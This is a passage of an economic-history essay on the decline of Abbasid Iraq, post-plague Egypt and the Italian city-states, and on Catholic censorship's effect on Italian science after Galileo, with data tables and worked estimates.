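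The provinces stopped sending taxes to the capital, and the government could no longer pay an army that cost about 200 million dirhams a year. Desperate for cash, the rival factions collected the annual land tax more than once a year. They also sold the right to collect it to tax farmers, who kept whatever they could extract above an agreed sum. The factions let unpaid soldiers plunder villages. In 869 the Zanj, African slaves who worked on flooded land in the far south, rebelled with the support of many peasants, and the government did not defeat them until 883. The caliph's annual income fell from 280 million dirhams in 846 to 38 million in 892. Harun's income could have hired more than half a million ordinary soldiers or craftsmen, but the caliph's income in 892 could have hired fewer than 15,000.

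An insecure ruler had little reason to maintain canals. In a made-up example, dredging a canal costs 100 dinars (gold coins) and raises tax revenue by 20 dinars a year for ten years. A caliph who expects to reign for ten years gains 100 dinars overall. One who expects to last three years gets back only 60, and would do better to spend the money on soldiers. But each neglected canal reduced the next harvest, which left less tax revenue for repairs.

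The *iqta* created the same problem on a smaller scale. Instead of paying soldiers and officials a salary, the government granted them the right to collect taxes from an area. Because the grants were usually short, a holder gained more by taking more from the peasants than by repairing a canal for the next holder. The government made some of these grants in the ninth century, and they became a common way to pay the army after 945, when the Buyids, a military dynasty from northern Iran, took control of Baghdad. The chronicler Miskawayh, who served the Buyids, complained that soldiers ruined their lands and then exchanged them for better ones. The *iqta* became widespread too late to have started the collapse, but it made recovery harder, as did further fighting. In about 937, for example, a general broke open the Nahrawan canal to delay a rival's army.

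### How far farming fell

Tax figures survive for 27 districts along the main canals from about 812, 846 and 918. Average revenue hardly changed between the first two dates, then fell by 64%. Economic historians used a medieval description of the canals to find which districts still had working weirs in the late ninth century. These weirs controlled the flow of water into smaller channels, and revenue fell only about half as much in the districts that had them. Neither distance from the Zanj capital nor salt in the soil made a detectable difference. The historians measured salt by how much wheat farmers grew compared with barley, which tolerates salt better. Salt had built up over thousands of years, so it was an unlikely cause of a collapse that took a few decades.

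These results support a political explanation but don't prove it. Officials had most reason to repair weirs where farmers were still paying tax, so a working weir may have been partly a result of a district's prosperity. With only 27 districts, the comparison could also miss a moderate effect of the revolt. Newer archaeological evidence is another reason not to blame the Zanj too much. Brown (2025) reports the first absolute dates for a large field system in the far south that historians had linked to Zanj labour. The dates show that people used it for much longer than previously thought.

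Tax receipts from the whole Sawad fell by 48% between 846 and 918. The harvest probably fell further, because wheat prices had risen and each coin represented less grain. In Baghdad the price of wheat rose 3.55 times between 850 and 950, according to Pamuk and Shatzmiller (2014), in *Plagues, Wages, and Economic Change in the Islamic Middle East, 700–1500*. If tax farmers collected a third more than they passed on, the harvest of 918 as a share of the harvest of 846 was

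0.52 ÷ 3.55 × 4/3 ≈ 0.20

This implies a fall of about 80%, which would have cut the population from 5.8 million to little more than a million. The estimate is rough because the tax farmers' third is a guess and the price increase covers a century rather than 72 years. If prices rose at a steady rate, they had risen only about 2.5 times by 918, and the harvest had fallen by about 72%.

Archaeological surveys leave little doubt that the fall was very large. People abandoned much of the southern plain between the ninth and tenth centuries, and parts of it are still deserted. Settlement east of the Tigris held up better. The collapse may have accelerated an older decline. Campopiano (2012) notes in *State, Land Tax and Agriculture in Iraq from the Arab Conquest* that Iraq's tax revenue fell significantly over the whole period from the conquest to 945.

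When the caliphs in Baghdad could no longer afford to support scholars, courts in Egypt, Persia and Spain did so, and the Golden Age continued there. The clearest fall in science's share of books began only in the eleventh century.

### Income per head before the Mongols

Total output can collapse without an equal fall in income per head if people die or leave. Pamuk and Shatzmiller estimated income per head from the wages of unskilled workers in towns. They calculated how many bare-bones baskets a wage would buy, each covering a cheap diet and a little cloth, fuel and rent for a family of four. They multiplied that number by $275, their figure for subsistence income in 1990 dollars, and then by between 1.4 and 1.9, because people with skills, land or capital earned more than labourers. For southern Iraq in 760, the lower estimate is 1.90 baskets × $275 × 1.7, or about $890.

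| Year | Southern Iraq: wage in baskets | Southern Iraq: GDP per head | Lower Egypt: wage in baskets | Lower Egypt: GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 1.90 | $890–990 | 2.07 | $800–910 |
| 1060 | 1.65 | $770–860 | 1.77 | $730–830 |
| 1220 | 1.55 | $640–720 | 1.41 | $580–660 |
| 1430 | no estimate | no estimate | 1.54 | $590–680 |

Incomes in both countries were highest at the start of the series. Pamuk and Shatzmiller attribute this partly to an earlier epidemic, the Justinian Plague, which broke out in 541 and kept returning until about 750. The survivors could demand higher wages and buy more meat, better cloth and books. Pamuk and Shatzmiller think this spending encouraged new crops, more specialised crafts and perhaps some of the period's inventions. Wages then fell as the population recovered. The Golden Age therefore fits Goldstone's definition of an efflorescence awkwardly,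 because for much of it income per head was falling while population grew.

Egypt's income per head fell by about as much as Iraq's before 1220, although its irrigation did not collapse on the same scale. Population growth explains this shared decline better than the ruin of Iraq's canals does, though the ruin probably made matters worse in Iraq for a time. A month's unskilled wage in Baghdad bought about 224 kilograms of wheat in 850, 155 in 950 and 190 in 1060.

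The Iraqi figures depend on fewer than a dozen wage records from before 1000 and fewer than a dozen from 1000 to 1258. Part of the later decline also results from an assumption. Pamuk and Shatzmiller used a smaller final multiplier for 1220 than for 1060 because they thought skilled work and manufacturing had been more important during the Golden Age. With the same multiplier in both years, Iraq's income per head would have fallen by 6% from 1060 to 1220 instead of about 17%.

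### The sack of Baghdad

In January 1258 a Mongol army under Hulegu, who soon afterwards paid for the observatory at Maragha, surrounded Baghdad, and the city surrendered in February. Hulegu had the caliph killed, and his soldiers spent days looting, burning buildings and massacring the inhabitants. Hulegu later told the king of France that more than 200,000 people had died. Some medieval writers put the toll at 800,000 or more, but these figures are hard to believe. Pamuk and Shatzmiller put Baghdad's population at 300,000–400,000 even in the ninth and tenth centuries, far below the 1.2 million in the estimates Goldstone collected.

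The Mongols destroyed books, but the story that the Tigris ran black with ink comes from much later writers. There is also no good evidence that the House of Wisdom, the palace library of the early caliphs, still existed in 1258. The astronomer Tusi took many manuscripts to Maragha. Teaching soon resumed at the Mustansiriyya, Baghdad's leading madrasa, and a governor serving the Mongols dug a new canal from the Euphrates.

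Merv and Nishapur, in the north-east of the Persian-speaking world, had perhaps suffered more in 1221, when Mongol armies massacred their people. Shiraz, in southern Iran, submitted and escaped destruction. The Mongols never conquered Egypt, whose Mamluk rulers defeated them in Palestine in 1260, and they never reached North Africa or Islamic Spain.

The sack ended five centuries of Abbasid rule in Baghdad, but Iraq's economic decline had begun long before. Its lasting effect on incomes is unknown because the last wage estimate for Baghdad is for 1220. Pamuk and Shatzmiller accept that the invasions hurt Iraq, Iran and Syria, but suspect that many historians have exaggerated the long-term damage.

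### The Black Death in Egypt

The Black Death reached Alexandria by ship in 1347 and killed between a quarter and a third of Egypt's people. Plague returned about 28 times by 1517, and the population may have fallen by more than 40% in total.

At first the survivors gained, as they did in Europe. An unskilled worker's monthly wage in Cairo bought about 175 kilograms of wheat in 1323 and 223 in 1385. But it bought only 140 in 1430 and 166 in 1480, both less than before the plague. In Britain and Holland, much of the gain in income lasted.

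Borsch (2014), in *Plague Depopulation and Irrigation Decay in Medieval Egypt*, explains the difference by how Egyptians irrigated their land. Each autumn, canals led the Nile flood into huge basins, where dikes held the water for forty to fifty days while it soaked the soil and left fertile mud. Farmers then drained the basins and sowed their crops. Every spring, workers had to dredge the canals and mend the dikes. Fifteenth-century writers wrote that the large shared works needed 120,000 men, not counting work on each village's own system. Borsch finds this realistic because similar work in the nineteenth century took roughly 90,000 to 165,000 men at least 100 days a year.

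A dike needs as much repair work as before when plague kills half the people behind it, so repairs take twice the share of the workforce. European farmers who survived the plague could give up their worst fields and keep the best. Egyptian villages could not give up land so easily, because basins were linked in chains of up to eight and one broken dike could ruin the land of many villages. The official al-Qalqashandi described the results in the early fifteenth century. The Nile often rose to 19 or 20 cubits, a level that had once threatened dangerous floods, but the fields still did not get enough water. In 1432 the river flooded some districts and left others dry.

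The landholders made this worse. Many were soldiers who could not leave their iqtas to their children. They raised rents, forced peasants to work without pay and kept taxes meant for irrigation.

Borsch estimates that Egypt's farm output was 50% below its 1315 level by 1400 and 58% below it by 1517. If population fell by 40% between 1315 and 1517, output per head fell by 30%, and if population halved, output per head fell by 16%. However, the estimates come from different kinds of records. The one for 1400 is based on treasury income, which would also have fallen if landholders kept more of the tax. The lowest estimate, 64% below the 1315 level in 1528, appears to rest on a survey of a single province in the Nile Delta.

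The timing supports Borsch, since reports of widespread neglect came about half a century after the first outbreak. But a shortage of workers cannot be the whole explanation. The Justinian Plague and its aftermath may also have reduced Egypt's population by a third, yet the country had high wages and cheap wheat in the eighth century. Unless the earlier plague was much milder in the countryside, the landholders' response probably decided whether survivors gained or lost. The Black Death ended a period of high total output, but income per head had already been very low in 1220. The plague's main effect on living standards was that Egyptians missed the lasting gains some Europeans made.

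### Kuran's legal explanation

None of these disasters explains why the Middle East did not later develop banks and large companies as western Europe did. Kuran (2004), in *Why the Middle East Is Economically Underdeveloped*, looks for the explanation in Islamic law. Merchants usually formed partnerships for a single trading mission, rarely with more than six partners, and the contract ended if any partner died. If each partner has a 2% chance of dying in a year, a partnership of five has a 10% chance of ending that year, and one of fifty has a 64% chance.

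European partnerships also ended when a partner died, but Kuran argues that inheritance rules made them easier to renew. Islamic law reserved two-thirds of an estate for a long list of relatives, any of whom could demand their share and refuse to continue the business. In parts of Europe, the eldest son inherited most of the property, so the surviving partners had only one heir to persuade. European firms could therefore grow larger, and the problems of running them led to better accounting, joint-stock companies and eventually corporations.

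The argument is weaker for merchants than for landowners, because inheritance by the eldest son mainly protected landed estates. Until the 1720s, London custom required merchants who were citizens to leave a third of their movable wealth to their children in equal shares, yet the city produced some of the world's largest trading companies.

Kuran's other main example is the waqf, the permanent endowment that also paid for madrasas. A rich family could protect property from confiscation by turning it into a waqf, which had to provide a public service but could also pay the founder a salary. The founder's instructions were supposed to bind the managers forever, so a waqf could not easily merge with another or switch from maintaining a fountain to supplying piped water. As a result, enormous resources stayed in uses chosen centuries earlier.

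The best evidence for Kuran's argument comes from religious minorities. Christians and Jews under Muslim rule could choose between legal systems, but before the eighteenth century they usually did business under Islamic law and were not much richer than Muslims. When they began to use modern Western law, they moved ahead in trade, banking and insurance. But foreign powers also gave some of these merchants protection and trading privileges that local Muslims did not have, so Western law was not their only advantage.

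The historian Roger Owen, reviewing Kuran's later book for MERIP (*Timur Kuran, The Long Divergence*, 2011), argues that Islamic law was more flexible in practice. Families used the waqf to avoid the inheritance rules, and lenders charged interest despite religious objections. Owen notes that China had many of the same handicaps without Islamic law, and thinks European imperialism should be central to the explanation. Malik, in *Is Middle East's Economic Descent a Legal or Political Failure?*, regards the law as at best a proximate cause, because its effect depended on who enforced it and what rulers wanted. Kuran's own history of the waqf gives this view some support. Landowners had adopted the waqf because rulers could seize their property, so political insecurity came before the legal rigidity.

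In *The Long Divergence*, Kuran (2010) dates the start of the law's drag on development to around the tenth century, which was after Iraq's canals had begun to fail. He does not claim that the law ever caused an absolute decline, and he thinks the rigidity of the waqf became disastrous only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. His theory is therefore about why the region later fell behind Europe, and the fall in Iraqi and Egyptian incomes before 1220 needs another explanation.

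## The economic decline of the Italian city-states

Northern Italy had the banks and large partnerships that Kuran found lacking in the Middle East, and for a time it was the richest part of Europe. *Italy's long-term economic performance* (Federico, Nuvolari and colleagues, 2025) estimates that around 1350 income per head was 60% higher in the centre and north of Italy than in England. By 1861, income per head in Italy as a whole was a third of England's. Over those five centuries, Italian incomes fell slightly while English incomes grew several times over. But some of Italy's leading industries did collapse, which historians have blamed on guilds, foreign rivals, plague and a closed ruling elite.

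### What northern Italy led in around 1500

Wool textiles were the most important manufactured goods in western European trade from the twelfth century to the eighteenth, according to *The Rise, Expansion, and Decline of the Italian Wool-Based Cloth Industries, 1100–1730* (Munro, 2012). Northern Italian cities made some of the finest wool textiles and much of Europe's silk cloth. Florentine and Genoese bankers moved money with bills of exchange, written orders to pay a sum in another city and currency. Venice's state shipyard, the Arsenal, built galleys that brought spices from Egypt and Syria. Glassmakers on the island of Murano had learned to make almost colourless glass in the fifteenth century.

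Many of the city-states' innovations were in how people did business. Since the eleventh century, Venetians had used a contract called the *colleganza*, in which an investor funded a voyage and a travelling merchant carried it out for a share of the profit, often a quarter. With a quarter share, if a voyage turned 100 ducats into 140, the merchant kept 10 and the investor received 130. Puga and Trefler (2014) point out in *International Trade and Institutional Change* that the contract opened long-distance trade to people with neither capital nor collateral. Double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction as both a debit and a credit, helped owners of large firms check the accounts of distant branches.

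Technology also advanced. Water-powered mills in Bologna twisted hundreds of silk threads at once, and in 1474 Venice passed a law that protected inventions from being copied for ten years.

### Relative and absolute decline

In *The long decline of a leading economy*, Malanima (2010) estimated GDP per head in central and northern Italy from 1300 to 1913. His figures rise to a peak around 1450, fall 28% by 1600 and then fluctuate without a clear trend until well into the nineteenth century. But he used prices and wages from Florence up to 1605 and from Milan afterwards, so the series describes those two cities better than the whole region.

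Federico and colleagues collected nearly 100,000 records of prices and wages from all over Italy. The table shows the trends they found in the centre and north.

| Period | Change in GDP per head over the period |
|---|---|
| 1328–1410 | +15% |
| 1411–1506 | −14% |
| 1507–1597 | +2% |
| 1598–1689 | +4% |
| 1690–1771 | −6% |
| 1772–1861 | +12% |

Only the fall between 1411 and 1506 is statistically significant. A single trend line over the whole period falls by about 9%. The changes for the separate periods do not add up to this figure because each comes from its own trend line through a volatile series. When Federico and colleagues looked only at Tuscany and Lombardy, the regions around Florence and Milan, they got results much closer to Malanima's. A fall of more than a quarter is therefore probably too large for the region as a whole.

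Both series are based on the wages of labourers and craftsmen, so they could miss changes in the profits of merchants and landowners. Other economic historians, who relied mainly on the share of people living in towns, found that income in the centre and north hardly changed between 1400 and 1861. None of these estimates shows a collapse in the seventeenth century, when the urban industries were failing.

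An economy declines in absolute terms when its own income falls, and in relative terms when others overtake it. The Netherlands overtook Italy around the middle of the sixteenth century, and England did so near the end of the seventeenth. (These dates are for the whole of Italy. The centre and north, which was richer than the south, would have kept its lead a little longer.) Income per head in Italy as a whole fell by 14.4% between 1328 and 1861, when it stood at 32.4% of the English level. If it had not fallen at all, it would have been at

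0.324 ÷ 0.856 ≈ 0.38

or 38% of the English level. English growth therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap. Broadberry and Zhai add that Italy had bursts of growth between 1300 and 1800, as Britain and the Netherlands did, but lost its gains in later periods of shrinking.

### Venetian woollen cloth

Venetian workshops made about 1,300 woollen cloths in 1516 and nearly 29,000 in 1602, according to figures compiled by the historian Domenico Sella. Output had fallen to roughly 10,000 a year by the 1650s and to about 2,000 by 1700.

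Venice's cloth industry grew partly because the wars that France and Spain fought over Italy between 1494 and 1559 damaged rival cloth towns. Venice specialised in heavy, finely dyed cloth and sold much of it in the Ottoman Empire. English merchants formed the Levant Company in 1581 to trade in the same markets. They sold lighter, cheaper cloth, and could accept a thin profit on it because they also made money on the raw silk and currants they took home. Dutch merchants later brought cloth from Leiden. Northern shipowners also had better-designed ships than the Venetians and charged less for freight.

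Venetian clothmakers could not easily respond in the obvious way, by making cheaper cloth, because the city's rules prescribed how they worked and its reputation depended on quality. A clothmaker who switched to thinner cloth risked losing the customers who still paid for the best, and might not have matched English prices anyway.

### Guild rules, taxes and wages

The economic historian Carlo Cipolla argued in 1952 that Italian cities had made themselves uncompetitive. Guilds defended old methods and traditional products while foreign customers were turning to cheaper, prettier goods. The guilds also kept wages high, and governments imposed heavy taxes.

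The argument about wages is disputed. Alfani (2011), in *Plague in Seventeenth Century Europe and the Decline of Italy*, notes that wages in northern Europe were even higher. But that comparison is mostly between large cities, and much English cloth came from villages where labour was cheaper. Leiden is a better counterexample because its cloth industry kept growing until the 1660s, even though it was a crowded city in a heavily taxed country with high wages.

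In 1997 Italian historians began a joint research project to re-examine Cipolla's case against the guilds. Mocarelli stresses in *Guilds Reappraised* that guilds certified the quality of goods and ensured that workers had served a proper apprenticeship. A buyer in Constantinople could not easily tell whether a dye would fade, so a trusted mark was worth paying for. The same rules could have helped Venice's industry in the sixteenth century but harmed it in the seventeenth, once buyers began to prefer cheaper cloth that faded sooner.

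### Copying by northern rivals

Richard Rapp, who studied Venetian industry in the 1970s, gave more weight to what competitors did. English and Dutch producers copied Italian goods, sometimes with false Venetian marks, and made them at lower cost. Venice forbade its glassmakers to emigrate, but enough left that workshops in Antwerp and London could also make glass in the Venetian style.

Rapp rejected the older view that new ocean routes to Asia and America had ruined Italy by drawing trade away from the Mediterranean. Federico and colleagues support him, finding no fall in income in the century after Columbus and Vasco da Gama. Venice's spice trade also remained substantial until the Dutch reached Asian markets around 1600. Northern European merchants took Venice's customers within the Mediterranean.

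Lower taxes and wages might not have been enough to win those customers back. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a Venetian cloth cost 100 ducats to make and deliver, including 15 in taxes and 35 in wages, and an English cloth cost 70. If Venice had abolished the tax and cut wages by a quarter, its cloth would still have cost about 76. To compete, Venetian clothmakers would have had to use less wool and labour in each cloth, which would have meant making a different product.

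The timing fits Rapp's explanation well, because output peaked about twenty years after the Levant Company began trading. His explanation does not account for the Venetians' failure to copy the English in return, which was probably due partly to the guild rules Cipolla describes.

### The plagues of 1629–31 and 1656–57

French and Spanish troops brought plague into northern Italy in October 1629, and it killed about 2 million people, roughly a third of the population. Another epidemic reached Naples in 1656 and spread through much of the south, the area around Rome, and Genoa. Alfani argues that these epidemics were far worse than anything in northern Europe at the time and helped start Italy's relative decline.

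The table gives his estimates of seventeenth-century plague deaths as a share of the population in about 1600. The last column shows the share of people living in towns of more than 10,000.

| Region | Killed by plague | Change in population, 1600–1700 | Urban share, 1600 and 1700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Italy | 30–35% | +3% | 14.4%, 13.0% (centre and north) |
| Kingdom of Naples | 30–43% | 0% (mainland south) | 14.9%, 12.2% (south) |
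| Dutch Republic | 15–25% | +33% | 24.3%, 33.6% |
| Spain | 18–19% | +9% | 11.4%, 9.0% |
| France | 11–14% | +16% | 5.9%, 9.2% |
| England and Wales | 8–10% | +22% | 5.8%, 13.3% |

Plague killed 33% of the people of Venice and 61% of the people of Verona in 1630–31, and about half the people of Genoa and Naples in 1656–57. Florence lost only about 14%. A typical outbreak in England killed 10–12% of the people in an infected town.

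The Dutch Republic lost perhaps a fifth of its people to plague and still grew, which seems to contradict Alfani's argument. Leiden lost more than a quarter of its inhabitants in 1635, while its cloth industry was expanding. Alfani answers that plague in England and the Netherlands mostly stayed in the towns, so villagers could move in and replace the dead. In Devon, 43% of parishes had no plague epidemic between 1565 and 1666. In northern Italy, burial registers from 83 communities show that only five escaped plague in the seventeenth century.

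Because the villages had lost as many people as the cities, recovery depended on births. Venice lost about 46,500 of its 141,000 inhabitants and took 70 to 80 years to make up the loss. This is consistent with the growth of northern Italy's population, which was a little over 0.5% a year after the epidemic. At 0.5%, a loss of that size takes 80 years to make up.

Evidence that cities suffered permanent damage is less settled. *Plague and long-term development* (Alfani and Percoco, 2014) compared 49 cities and found that those hit only in 1629–30 recovered quickly. Lasting decline appeared only in cities, such as Venice, that had also had plague in 1575–77. The published version (2019) covers 56 cities and reports that a severe epidemic in 1629–30 was enough to put a city on a lower growth path. The result needs caution because it changed this much with a slightly larger sample and a revised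 analysis. Both versions also measure city size, which is a poor guide to how well the inhabitants lived.

Plague can even raise income per head by leaving more land for each survivor, and Malanima thinks the seventeenth-century epidemics did so. Federico and colleagues describe the link between population and income with the equation

ln *y* = *A* + *b* ln *N*

where *y* is income per head, *N* is population and *A* is the efficiency of the economy. For 1411–1506 they estimate *b* at about −0.41. At that rate, the loss of a third of the population would raise income per head by about 18%. For 1598–1689 their estimate is −0.14, which implies a gain of only 6% and is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Survivors therefore seem to have gained less than the fifteenth-century pattern would predict. That could be because the plague killed skilled workers whom nobody could quickly replace,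 as Alfani suggests, or because Italy was losing its export markets in the same decades.

The plague of 1630 cannot have started the decline of Venice's cloth industry, because output had already fallen well below its peak. It probably made recovery much harder, because the industry lost workers, skills and local customers within about a year while its competitors kept growing.

### Venice's closed elite

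Puga and Trefler trace a much older change in Venice. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, merchants who had grown rich from trade ended the hereditary rule of the doge, the head of state, and set up a parliament, the Great Council. New families kept entering trade through the colleganza, and then entered politics. Between 1297 and 1323, the richest families made council membership hereditary, a change historians call the *Serrata* ("closure"). They admitted some of the newly rich to avoid a revolt, and the enlarged nobility then kept everyone else out of the most profitable trade.

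To test this account, Puga and Trefler examined the names of 8,178 men elected to the council between 1261 and 1296 and found that the old families had been losing seats to newcomers. Surviving contracts show that after the closure, the colleganza became largely a privilege of powerful nobles. Puga and Trefler also mapped 6,959 noble marriages from 1400 to 1599. The families at the centre of this network dominated the galley trade, and most of them had also dominated the council before the closure.

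There is strong evidence that the closure happened, but only weak evidence linking it to the economic decline. The closure came almost three centuries before cloth output peaked. In Puga and Trefler's model, barriers to trade push people into crafts, and by the mid-1500s industry had overtaken shipping as the main source of Venetian growth. If the model is right, the closure may have helped the cloth industry grow. The English merchants who took Venice's customers also had a monopoly, since the Levant Company kept most of their countrymen out of the trade. Florence and Milan, which had different political histories, also lost most of their woollen industries.

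The closure may still have weakened Venice's response to northern shipping. A small group of nobles controlled the galleys and had little reason to welcome outsiders with cheaper ships. After 1500, these nobles also increasingly evaded their duty to lend the galleys to the state in wartime.

### Rural industry and raw silk

Figures for the large cities exaggerate the decline, as Cipolla conceded, because some manufacturing moved to villages and small towns, where labour was cheaper and guilds were weaker. Sella found that these rural industries held up well in the later seventeenth century, and Rapp thought that even Venice had gradually shifted to other kinds of work.

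Federico and colleagues estimate that industry and services made up a slightly larger share of GDP in the eighteenth century than in the fourteenth and fifteenth. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they inferred the share mainly from the size of towns, using the nineteenth-century relationship between towns and occupations, and did not count rural workers directly. The stability of income per head is better evidence that people found other work.

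Much of that work was in silk. Farmers in the Po valley planted more mulberry trees, whose leaves feed silkworms, and water-powered mills twisted the silk into thread for weavers in Lyon and London. Italian technique was still ahead in this trade. John Lombe is said to have copied the designs of mills in Piedmont, in north-western Italy, and his family's silk mill at Derby, finished in 1721, was one of the first factories in England. But Italians were now often selling thread to foreigners who did the more profitable weaving and dyeing. Rural cloth was also usually plainer than the cloth it replaced, so the same number of workers may have produced less value.

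Venetians also copied the English. In 1718 Nicolò Tron, a nobleman and Venice's former ambassador in London, brought English workers to Schio, on the Venetian mainland, to make English-style cloth. English merchants had begun to take Venice's customers more than a century earlier.

### Was the Italian boom Smithian?

Mokyr attributes the wealth of the medieval Italian cities mainly to Smithian growth, and the evidence broadly supports him. Bills of exchange, partnerships and regular convoys widened markets and let each place specialise. Incomes in central and northern Italy were already high around 1350, but showed no lasting rise over the next five centuries. Smithian growth would produce this pattern if merchants had already connected most of the markets within their reach by 1350.

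Renaissance Italy is a doubtful example of an efflorescence. *Italy in the Renaissance* (Malanima, 2018) revisits a 1960s debate in which Roberto Lopez and Harry Miskimin argued that the Renaissance was a period of economic depression, and Carlo Cipolla replied that their evidence was too thin. The new estimates partly support Lopez and Miskimin. Income per head rose by about 40% in the twenty years after the Black Death, when far fewer people shared the land, and fell during the fifteenth century as the population recovered. Population, trade and incomes probably grew together earlier, between about 950 and 1350, but the annual estimates begin too late to show this.

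A Smithian boom, driven by trade and specialization, was likely to level off, but Venice also lost customers because its advantages were easy to copy. English and Dutch merchants could learn to keep accounts, insure ships and imitate a popular cloth, and then do the same work more cheaply. Italy would have needed a steady supply of new techniques to stay ahead. Around 1600 it still had some of the best natural philosophers in Europe, though they were subject to the Inquisition and the Index of banned books.

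## Science and censorship in Italy after Galileo

The Roman Inquisition convicted Galileo in 1633 for defending the view that the Earth moves around the Sun. The trial did not stop Italian science. Ten years later, in Florence, his follower Evangelista Torricelli found that the air presses on everything beneath it. But by 1700 most of the leading work in physics and astronomy came from north of the Alps. Historians have blamed the shift on the Church's censors, unreliable patrons and a weaker economy.

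### How Catholic censorship worked

Catholic authorities began publishing lists of forbidden books in response to the Protestant Reformation. The University of Paris issued one in 1544, and Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index of Prohibited Books in 1559. The Roman list banned more than 500 authors, according to the historian Hannah Marcus in *Censoring Leonhart Fuchs*. One was Fuchs, a Protestant botanist who did not write about religion. A revised Index of 1564 banned everything by some authors, past and future, and only particular books by others. Readers who kept a banned book risked excommunication and the loss of their property. Authors also needed a licence from a censor to print anything new.

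Many banned books stayed in use. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Marcus, 2020) describes how censors crossed out offending passages and let the rest circulate. In one medical bibliography, a censor removed only the word "useful" from a description of Fuchs's work. Professionals could also apply for permission to read banned books. Doctors argued they needed these books to treat patients, and Church officials often agreed. The physician Francesco Redi had a licence from the Inquisition to keep many in his library.

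*Fermat's dilemma* (2018) quotes letters telling the Scottish mathematician James Gregory, who had published in Padua, that nobody could get his books in Italy. Yet the Inquisition may have quietly helped an Amsterdam bookseller sell an openly Copernican atlas in Italy in 1660, according to the historian Daniel Stolzenberg. Graney (2024) examines his argument in *Stolzenberg's "The Holy Office in The Republic of Letters" Revisited*.

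### Galileo's trial and its effects

In 1533 Pope Clement VII heard about Copernicus's theory of a stationary Sun and liked it. But in 1616 the Inquisition's advisers declared the idea absurd and heretical, and the Church suspended Copernicus's book pending corrections. Galileo went to Rome in 1624 to persuade the new pope, Urban VIII, to change the Church's position, but left after six weeks without success. The Analog Antiquarian's *The Dialogue* (2026) points out that Urban was facing a religious war in Germany and had little to gain from a theory that might unsettle the faithful.

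Galileo thought he could still discuss Copernicus's theory. Censors licensed his *Dialogue*, which came out in Florence in 1632, but it clearly favoured the theory and gave one of the pope's arguments to a character called Simplicio. The Inquisition banned the book, made Galileo renounce the theory and confined him to his house until he died in 1642.

Heilbron's *Science in the Shadow of the Vatican* describes three later scientists who had to work around the ban. One, Geminiano Montanari, censored himself while he taught at Bologna, in the pope's territory, and spoke more freely after he moved to Padua, which belonged to Venice. Another, Giuseppe Ferroni, was a Jesuit whose order made him teach Aristotle. He wrote a dialogue in which two students explain Copernicus thoroughly in order to refute him, but then offer only feeble objections.

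Francesco Bianchini, who studied under both men, turned from physics to ancient history after he settled in Rome. Heilbron thinks rumours about Bianchini's orthodoxy may have been one reason. During the 1690s inquisitors pursued some of his friends, who believed that matter consists of tiny particles. In 1728 Bianchini nevertheless published observations of Venus with diagrams that put the Earth in orbit around the Sun. He explained that the diagrams would otherwise have been 75% larger, and the censors praised him. Ferroni's students learned Copernican astronomy despite the ban, so Bianchini's change of subject was probably the greater loss to science, though historians who count banned books would miss it.

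### Measuring the effect of censorship

In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) tried to estimate the damage from censorship, including such changes of subject. They listed 2,944 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities or academies between 1400 and 1749, and checked whether the Church had ever banned any of their work. They measured each scholar's quality by the number of publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions.

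| Period | Published scholars, Italy | Share with banned work | Median publications, Italy | Median publications, Europe | Median publications, Britain and Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–69 | 210 | 7% | 72 | 27 | 15 |
| 1470–1539 | 401 | 11% | 93 | 53 | 77 |
| 1540–1609 | 773 | 8% | 73 | 61 | 146 |
| 1610–79 | 778 | 7% | 40 | 59 | 210 |
| 1680–1749 | 782 | 5% | 27 | 51 | 137 |

At first, banned authors were far more prolific than their colleagues. Among scholars of 1470–1539, the median author whose books the Church later banned had about 1,200 publications. By 1680–1749, the median for banned authors was about 170. Blasutto and de la Croix infer that the ablest people had moved to safer subjects, citing Michelangelo Ricci, a competent mathematician who became an authority on Church law.

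In their model, every book is either safe or revolutionary. Each generation reads some of the books it inherits, keeps the best ideas of each kind and adds new ones, and printers publish whichever kind looks better. Censors remove a fraction β of the revolutionary books. Readers then find fewer good ones and write worse ones, so printers switch to safe subjects. If *m* is the revolutionary share in one 70-year period, the share in the next is

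*m*′ = (1 − β)*m*² ÷ [(1 − β)*m*² + (1 − *m*)²]

Squaring the shares widens the lead of the more common kind of book in each period. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that the Church removed 18% of revolutionary books. If the share of revolutionary books starts at 51.5% in 1470–1539, close to Blasutto and de la Croix's estimate, the formula gives 48%, 41% and 29% for the next three periods. Without censorship, it gives 53%, 56% and 62%.

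Without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been an estimated 43% higher in 1680–1749. About half of this effect comes from the shift to safe subjects and the rest from the missing books. If income per head had not fallen, the average would have been only 12% higher. Estimates of the effect of censorship from other versions of the model range from 27% to 59%.

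The 43% is an increase in the average logarithm of publications per scholar, so the increase in publications themselves is much larger. In the model, the average rises from 4.2 to 6.0 without censorship, which takes a typical scholar from about 67 publications to about 400. The real Italian average was 3.4, and raising it by 43% takes a typical scholar from 30 publications to about 130. By either calculation, removing fewer than one in five revolutionary books cuts output by more than three-quarters.

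The size of this effect depends on how close Italy was to a tipping point. If the revolutionary share had started at 48.5% instead of 51.5%, it would have fallen to 38% by 1680–1749 under the formula, even without censorship. If it had started above about 55%, it would have kept rising despite the Index. Nobody has counted the revolutionary books of 1500, so Blasutto and de la Croix chose the starting share that best fitted their other data. An error of a few percentage points could reverse the result.

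Publication counts are also a rough measure of science. A popular poet with many reprints scores highly, while Torricelli described his work on air pressure only in letters. Italy fell behind the rest of Europe in every field that Blasutto and de la Croix could identify. If censorship had mainly moved talent out of physics and into law or poetry, the safe fields should have fallen behind less.

Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) provide evidence of censorship's damage that does not rely on this model. *Freedom of the Press?* found that censorship reduced the printing of banned authors and harmed the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities. Local editions of the Index came out at different times, so the researchers could compare printing in the decades before and after each one, as CAGE (2022), a research centre at Warwick, explains. This is good evidence that the Index worked, though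 it does not show how much of Italy's scientific decline the Index caused.

### Other explanations for the decline

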